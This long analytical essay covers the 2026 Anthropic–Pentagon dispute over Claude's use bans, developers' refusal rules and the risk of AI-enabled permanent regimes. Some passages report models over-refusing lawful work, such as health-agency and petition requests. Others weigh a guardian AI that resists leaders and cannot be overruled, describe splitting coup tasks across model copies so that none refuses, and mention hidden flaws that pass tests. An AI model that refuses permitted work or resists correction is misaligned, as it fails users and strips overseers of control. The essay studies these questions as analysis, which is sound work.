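In 2026 the American government accused an AI company of trying to control the armed forces, and the company warned that the government might use AI against its own citizens.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was installed.

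In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people.

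The dispute then escalated quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused on Anthropic's behalf. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases.
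- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation, a label that, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes, normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries.
- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

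Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. But the Pentagon did have a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans, which could be unworkable in a battle.

He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from media reports, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

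### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement power that Congress created after 2010 concerns about attacks on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
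| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

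Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which matters more for democracy because a government may choose its suppliers, but the Constitution forbids it to punish a company for its opinions.

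The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during active fighting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is a familiar reason for judicial restraint, but it would also apply in an emergency that a leader might use to justify seizing power.

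Judge Karen Henderson dissented in September. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

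On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

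The designation under the 2018 law stands. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but the Californian injunction stops it from enforcing the broader ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 20 November Michael confirmed that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a risk and did not use Claude for "war activities". He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in the court record.

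Anthropic survived the punishment, and its shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. It had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. A smaller company facing a comparable loss might have given in.

### Who represented the public

Trump and Hegseth said they did. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief, not to a technology company (quoted in MeriTalk). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is more moderate. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the court overlooked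 how uncertain operations become when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

A sound democratic principle supports this. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board, and another company might use the same freedom to impose worse conditions, such as refusing to help defend an ally it disliked. A state that needed a supplier's permission for each lawful policy would be weak in the way Bullock and colleagues fear.

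But Anthropic did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything, because the Pentagon could buy from other developers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to one. An elected president also has only the powers that the law allows, and must respect free speech and due process. The court in California ruled that the government had violated both. Anthropic therefore had the better case against being punished for declining to take part, even though the government had the better claim to decide military policy.

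Neither side had asked the public about the two uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wants new laws on AI surveillance, or even a constitutional amendment. He sees legitimate defensive uses for autonomous weapons but worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder also reports that the government gets Claude through partners such as Palantir, whose software helps immigration officers track down migrants. Amodei's products could thus strengthen an autocracy at home without violating either of his limits.

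A supplier's refusal is also a weak check if a competitor takes the contract. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". In July OpenAI published principles under which its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and says the company supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

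If OpenAI's limits are enforceable, the Pentagon has accepted much of what it punished another company for demanding. But these limits are contract terms, which the Pentagon and OpenAI can change without telling voters. A law would be harder to change quietly and would bind every supplier.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

A contract can forbid a use, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing the violation. A model that refuses the task could prevent that use even on a classified network that its developer cannot see. Developers have begun to write rules for such refusals.

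The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Its reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme, illegitimate control of society is one of the few things Claude must never do.

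The constitution also restricts how Claude may refuse. Claude can decline to take part, but it must not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained, even if Anthropic behaves very badly. Anthropic says the document applies to its general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised models. This is a significant gap because a coup would be more likely to involve a military model than a public chatbot.

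OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, give more weight to what people ask for. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Its other values include preserving human agency and minimising harm. The 2025 version said that nobody should use the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes.

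Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than break a rule to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies want people to be able to stop their models. This ability is the main protection against a misaligned AI, but it does not protect against a coup by the person who has the authority to stop and start the model. Anthropic's rules address this case most explicitly, but they rely on Claude to recognise an illegitimate order, and a clever plotter would make the order look legitimate.

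### Whether models do refuse

Written rules do not guarantee how AI models will behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people and language models instructions for a task in which misreporting a die roll earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models generally obeyed far more often than the people did. Prohibiting cheating reduced it, especially when the prohibition named the specific kind, but did not reliably stop it. The models tested are now old, and misreporting a die roll is very different from overthrowing a government. The comparison still matters because greater obedience is what a ruler would gain by replacing people with machines.

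Models can also refuse when they should help. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In experiments on political requests, Liu and colleagues found that models often refused to help with lawful, peaceful activity. A model that won't help anyone organise a petition may be cautious, but it is failing to distinguish legitimate political activity from illegitimate activity.

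It would be difficult to design a realistic test of whether a model would refuse to help with a coup. A plotter could divide the work into tasks that look harmless separately, such as drafting an emergency decree, planning road closures around a parliament and finding out which judges are abroad. A model that saw all of these tasks might have good reason to refuse, but a careful plotter would give them to different copies, and a copy that saw only one would have no good reason to refuse it.

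Another obstacle is that, under the appeals court's ruling, a government can lawfully exclude a model because it might refuse, and buy a more obedient one. The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and cited the refusals at the health agency. The court found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The concern is real, because if every copy of a model made the same mistaken refusal, an entire force might stop at once. Still, refusal would be a dependable check only if the law required it of every model the armed forces use.

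### AI as guardian of a constitution

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in October 2026 that some transfer of authority to AI may be the only way to keep a democracy. Like Davidson, he starts from the observation that would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers and soldiers who believe in democratic rule. Once machines do both jobs, someone has to command the military machines. If the president commands them alone, he or she can stage a coup at any time. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs must all agree, they can rule together as an oligarchy. Requiring most voters to approve each order with a private digital key would avoid this, but Alexander doubts that any country would do it.

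Alexander's solution is to align military AI with democracy itself rather than with any person or group. He calls this "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army later saw itself as the guardian of his republic. He argues that this would not differ fundamentally from the present, since a democracy already depends on what its soldiers believe, though it would be more final.

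The Turkish example also shows the danger of relying on a guardian to protect the constitution. Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997, each time in the name of protecting the state. A guardian strong enough to stop a president can also remove one, and it must decide for itself when the constitution is under attack. Courts and legislators often disagree about that. Two American courts, for example, disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions.

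Much depends on what the AI does after it refuses:

| Design | Response to an order to cancel an election | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys whoever is in charge | Carries it out | The leader keeps power illegally |
| Refuses but accepts shutdown | Stops work | The leader retrains it or switches to another model |
| Guards the constitution | Resists the leader | It is mistaken or misaligned, and nobody can overrule it |

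Anthropic's published rules follow the middle design. This design lets people correct a faulty AI, but it protects democracy only if no single person can retrain the AI. A state could require a court and several branches of government to approve any change to the AI in its weapons. Like Alexander's example of three officials who must agree, this rule would fail if everyone whose approval was needed conspired. A larger and more varied group would be harder to bring into a plot, but slower to fix an urgent fault.

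Alexander also considers stronger proposals. Voters could amend the constitution to let an AI run for president, and he asks why anyone would reject a candidate who was wiser, kinder and more honest than every human rival. Or each citizen could train a personal AI on their political views and send it to negotiate and vote in a parliament of such AIs, while keeping the right to overrule it. He distinguishes these proposals from the belief that AI should replace humanity. He thinks the state exists to provide services such as order and coordination, so people should be as free to automate it as they are to automate rubbish collection.

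That comparison leaves out a government's control of the police and courts. A city can dismiss robot dustmen it is unhappy with because they don't control either, but an AI government would control the institutions needed to enforce its own dismissal. Alexander also assumes that his presidential candidate is perfectly aligned, and voters would have no proven way to check whether a real candidate was.

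### The dispute of November 2026

These ideas became a public controversy in November 2026, when Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The article also described an old company slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that suggested a "utopia ruled by god in a box" in response to a question about a vision for a better world. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said humans should stay in charge.

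Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said he had consistently argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). The distinction is clear at the extremes but less so in between. For example, an AI that decides who gets a disability payment completes a task but also exercises state power over a citizen.

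In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely accepted part of the case for handing control to machines. If robot surgeons were always better than human ones, he wrote, it might become unethical to let a person operate. But he argued that while individuals may choose to delegate particular decisions to machines, a small group of technologists should not make that choice permanently for everyone. He also doubted that Amodei would ever fully submit to governments, and asked readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to giving a government some say in its use.

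The Pentagon dispute complicates that comparison. Obeying the government is a better choice for Lovely's entrepreneur if that government is accountable than if it punishes critics. Alexander's argument has a similar problem, because the company staff and officials who would align a guardian AI with democracy are the people it is meant to restrain. Any version of his plan would therefore need outsiders to inspect the training before the armed forces depended on the AI.

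Davidson proposes a more limited role for AI. He thinks crises might unfold ten times faster, so a government that took a day to decide would in effect be taking ten. Giving one trusted leader emergency powers would be quick but extremely dangerous. He would prefer AI systems to gather information, advise officials and negotiate draft agreements between governments within a day, with elected leaders making the final decisions. This keeps authority with people, at least formally. It would be harder to ensure that those leaders had enough time and independent advice to reject what the systems proposed.

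## Whether a regime could become permanent

How much a seizure of power matters in the long run depends mostly on how long the resulting regime lasts. A dictatorship that falls after fifty years may have killed millions of people, but the survivors can hold elections and rebuild. If humanity survives for a million years, those fifty years will be 0.005% of that time. People who think regime type will shape the far future therefore usually believe that AI could make a regime permanent, or close to it.

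Lock-in means that a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in* records a stricter definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, an AGI singleton (a single world decision-maker) whose values do not change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought names several developments that could have such lasting effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings, but it is not confident that any of them will occur. It guesses that the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power.

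### How autocracies have ended

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies the leaders, so a junta that overthrows another can count as a new regime. Autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

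More than half of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes led to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies brought democracy. A country can therefore stay autocratic for centuries even if none of its regimes lasts long. Each breakdown still gives the country's people a chance of something better, which a locked-in regime would take away.

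*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of every kind, including democracies. Coups were the most common way for a regime to end. Regimes also very commonly ended because the people in power changed the rules themselves, for example by liberalising. A leader's natural death was among the rarest causes.

| Cause | Example | Could AI remove it? |
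|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Stalin's successor released most of his slave labourers | Largely, if AI kept carrying out a dead ruler's wishes or helped to keep the ruler alive |
| Coup | Egyptian officers overthrew their king in 1952 | Partly, because machines could replace disloyal soldiers, but someone could seize control of the machines |
| Revolt | Mass protests brought down the Shah | Largely, if automated policing worked and the ruler no longer needed workers |
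| Defeat in war | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany | Only for a state with no serious rival |
| Changed beliefs | Gorbachev's reforms got out of his control | Only if the rulers gave up the power to change the AI's aims |

### How small yearly risks add up

If a regime has the same chance *q* of ending every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
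|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, like military regimes | 8 years | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 2%, like monarchies | 50 years | 36% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.4% | 250 years | 82% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.5% | 90% |

Suppose each of the five causes above contributes 0.4 percentage points to the 2% yearly risk. A ruler who eliminated four of them would still face a yearly risk of 0.4%. The regime would be about ten million times likelier to last 1,000 years, but its chance of doing so would still be under 2%. Permanence requires removing nearly every cause, including those nobody has thought of, because even a yearly risk of 0.01% would almost certainly end a regime within a million years.

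A small chance of lock-in can account for most of a dictatorship's expected lifespan. Suppose someone sees a 95% chance that a new dictatorship would face a 2% yearly risk of collapse, and a 5% chance that AI would cut that risk to 0.01%. The dictatorship's expected life is then 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 550 years, and 500 of those years come from the unlikely case. Two people can therefore agree on how AI will affect politics over the next fifty years but disagree widely about how much it matters, because they assign different probabilities to lock-in.

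Historical data cannot show which of them is right. To be 95% confident that a type of regime had a yearly risk of failure below 0.01%, researchers would need a combined total of about 30,000 years of such regimes without a single failure. The risk also varies over time. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down in each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. The case for lock-in therefore has to rest on reasons to think AI would remove the causes of past failures.

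### Caplan's dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, and concluded that it was largely by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only defeat in war removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good, and in his view the system ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it.

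Caplan thinks leaders lost faith mainly because they could see freer countries. News of richer and happier people got in, and senior officials were especially likely to see those people for themselves. A totalitarian regime could close its borders to protect its future leaders from such doubts, but it would then learn less from abroad and fall behind. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who were not totalitarian, had a similar experience. They severely restricted foreign contact in the 1630s and stayed in power for more than two centuries, then fell in 1868, 15 years after American warships arrived that they could not resist.

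A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer neighbour to envy, and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would prolong such a regime, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees secret sceptics inside the party as the greater threat, and imagines rulers finding them with brain scans or genetic tests. AI might offer a simpler method by reducing the number of officials the party needs, and therefore the number of potential sceptics.

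In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he put at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His evidence is thin, since the Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that he counts it as basically one observation.

Regimes in Djuve and colleagues' data rarely end through a leader's natural death, but this does not refute Caplan, because he is interested in what a successor does with the regime. Under Deng Xiaoping the Communist Party stayed in power, so by most definitions the regime survived, but Chinese people could resume relatively normal lives. Caplan classes China since then as authoritarian, and thinks such regimes suffer much less than totalitarian ones from comparison with the outside world because many of them provide reasonable prosperity. Contact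 with richer democracies may therefore do little to change the minds of China's present leaders.

### Holding values fixed

Caplan's rulers still needed loyal human successors. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how AI could make them unnecessary:

1. **Store the values exactly.** A written constitution can keep its wording for centuries while its readers come to understand it differently. A regime could instead store an AI system that understood its founders' wishes, or perhaps digital copies of the founders' minds, and consult them whenever a new situation arose.
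2. **Have AI carry them out.** AI officials and police would not age or have to train a new generation. The regime could compare them with the stored originals and reset any whose aims had drifted.
3. **Have no outside rival.** An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could stop anyone from replacing it. It would not necessarily have to conquer the world, because most of the major powers could set it up by agreement.

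Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and their argument applies to good values as well as bad ones.

Exact storage is the easiest part to believe. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its records and repairs them once a year by majority vote, and each bit (a single 0 or 1) in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between repairs. The vote gets a bit wrong only if that bit flips in at least two copies, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further.

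This protects against accidents that strike the copies independently, but not against a mistake they all share. If the founders described their wishes badly, or trained an AI that only seemed to understand them, the regime would preserve the error just as carefully.

### The first AGI project as a world government

A regime might end up without a rival even if nobody planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins with a decision that whoever builds AGI must make about what aims to give it. The obvious choice is to let the project's governing board settle doubtful cases and change the rules when necessary. If the AI is aligned, the board then controls it and the systems it helps to build.

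In a large enough intelligence explosion, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a competing system. Unless others stopped it in time, the project's board would in effect govern the world and could choose whether to share its power.

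How likely a regime is to become permanent depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much the project behind it relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to establish such a regime, because its government could take it over first. Nobody could take over a government in the same way, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the chip suppliers would be even harder to stop.

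Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian, though it calls its recommendations weakly held. A coalition would best protect against a dictator inside the project, but it would also be the hardest arrangement for outsiders to restrain.

Forethought's reasons for leaving autocracies out of the coalition include a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But by V-Dem's count, 26% of the world's people live in democracies, so even a coalition of every democracy would leave nearly three-quarters of humanity without a vote in the world government. Most of these people cannot remove their present rulers either. Forethought would offer excluded countries large benefits and credible assurances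 of their sovereignty, partly so that they do not attack the project or cut corners on safety to beat it.

### What could undo a lock-in

A regime that relied on AI might not last, because the AI might not be aligned. Amodei calls today's systems "unpredictable and difficult to control", and warns that a flaw could arise in training but stay hidden during tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. For a ruler to last a thousand years, every such flaw would have to stay harmless throughout. But misalignment might not free anyone, because an AI that overthrew its ruler could itself become the permanent regime.

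Rulers may also disagree or change their minds. Members of a founding group would have to agree on which values to make permanent, and each might fear that the others would get their way forever. A single ruler who kept the power to revise the AI's aims could later be persuaded to use it, as could any heir, but a ruler who gave it up could never correct a mistake. Many rulers would probably put off deciding whether to give up that power, and some would die or be removed before they decided.

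Rival states are currently the most obvious obstacle to a permanent regime. The best American and Chinese models are only months apart in capability, and both countries have nuclear weapons. As long as that balance lasts, an autocrat can still lose a war, and officials can compare their own country with a freer one.

It is harder to assess whether a regime could survive unforeseen events. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He adds that such regimes can respond very effectively to dangers they take seriously. Honest AI advisers might report the bad news that people are afraid to, and a regime that consulted AI about its founders' wishes could adapt to new conditions, but to be permanent it would still have to survive every new disease, weapon and idea.

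These objections are much stronger against a regime lasting trillions of years than against one lasting a few centuries. A regime with a 0.1% risk of ending each year, ten times the figure in the last row of the table, would have a 74% chance of lasting 300 years, or about ten generations.

### One world regime or several

Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian states could also last a long time, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Officials in each state would see only misery abroad, so they would not lose faith in their own system by comparing it with others, and a permanent enemy would help sustain ideological fervour. But each state would have to keep pace with the others, and any of them might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

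Whether authoritarian rule could become permanent depends a good deal on the number of states. Suppose each has a 0.1% yearly chance of liberalising, independently of the others. The chance that none liberalises in 1,000 years is 37% with one state, 5% with three and less than 0.01% with ten. A newly free state might not survive among hostile neighbours, though, and several armed powers could fight a catastrophic war. Authoritarian regimes could also agree to help one another stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, since a pact among the major powers could create the same kind of permanent institution as a conquest.

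A single world regime removes the danger of war between states, but it also leaves people nowhere to escape to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". This would be true of an elected world government as well as a dictatorship.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main reason to accept this risk. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argues that global governance and comprehensive surveillance would protect against many dangerous technologies, such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. He says the strength of this reason depends on how likely such technologies are. Caplan replies that turning to world government for protection could lead to something worse. Neither has a reliable estimate of the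 two dangers, but the dispute gives some reason to prefer international bodies with narrow powers, such as inspecting laboratories, over a government with unlimited power.

### Whether democracy could be locked in

The same methods could protect free elections. A coalition of democracies might give its AI the guardian role that Alexander proposes, including the power to restrain even the coalition's own leaders.

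One argument for guarding against permanent autocracy is that a country could enter it but not leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming an autocracy, and an autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, the country will be democratic 80% of the time, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If AI reduces the autocracy's chance of ending to 0.01% and the democracy's risk stays the same, the country will be democratic only 2% of the time, even though a democracy is still unlikely to fall in any particular year. To get back to 80%, the democracy's yearly risk would have to fall to 0.0025%.

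It is difficult to decide which democracy to preserve. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and an incorruptible guardian of the Swiss constitution of 1900 might have continued to exclude them. Today's democracies may be making equally serious mistakes, and Forethought notes that neither a democratic coalition nor a global democracy would represent animals, digital minds or people not yet born. It would be safer to make only three things permanent: people's power to remove their rulers, their freedom to criticise them and their ability to revise everything else.

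Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. Few people would say that this makes Germany undemocratic. A majority that abolished elections would take the choice away from every later majority, so banning this leaves future voters with more power than they would otherwise have. A permanent rule about taxes or religion would leave them with less, because they could not change what earlier voters had decided.

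The German ban also depends on people, because later generations appoint the judges who interpret it and Germans could still adopt a new constitution. An AI guardian that nobody could overrule would prevent them from either reinterpreting the ban or replacing the constitution. Thomas Jefferson went to the other extreme in 1789, proposing that every constitution expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living.

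Even a narrow rule has to specify who can vote, and AI could make that very difficult. Forethought expects countries to be able to increase their populations rapidly after AGI, for example by creating digital citizens. If each person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. Forethought therefore suggests giving every member of the coalition a fixed share of the votes, but accepts that the shares could become very unfair. Suppose one country starts with 60 million people and 60% of the votes, and another with 40 million and 40%. If the second country's population grows tenfold and the first's doesn't grow, the second will have 87% of the people but still only 40% of the votes.

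To avoid a permanent settlement at the start, Forethought proposes that the coalition govern the project for a set number of years and then negotiate new terms. By then, people would have thought more about the problem and could use AI to help. The satellite organisation Intelsat started this way in 1964, and permanent agreements replaced its interim ones in 1973.

Intelsat's members could not take over the world if the talks failed, but a board that controlled superintelligence might refuse to negotiate when the time came, much as the elite in Acemoglu's model has no reason to keep sharing its income once the threat of revolt has passed. The coalition could try to prevent this by designing the AI to stop obeying the board if the members had not approved new terms by the deadline. That would require alignment as reliable as any dictator would need, and the members would have to decide in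 advance who would control the AI if they could not agree.
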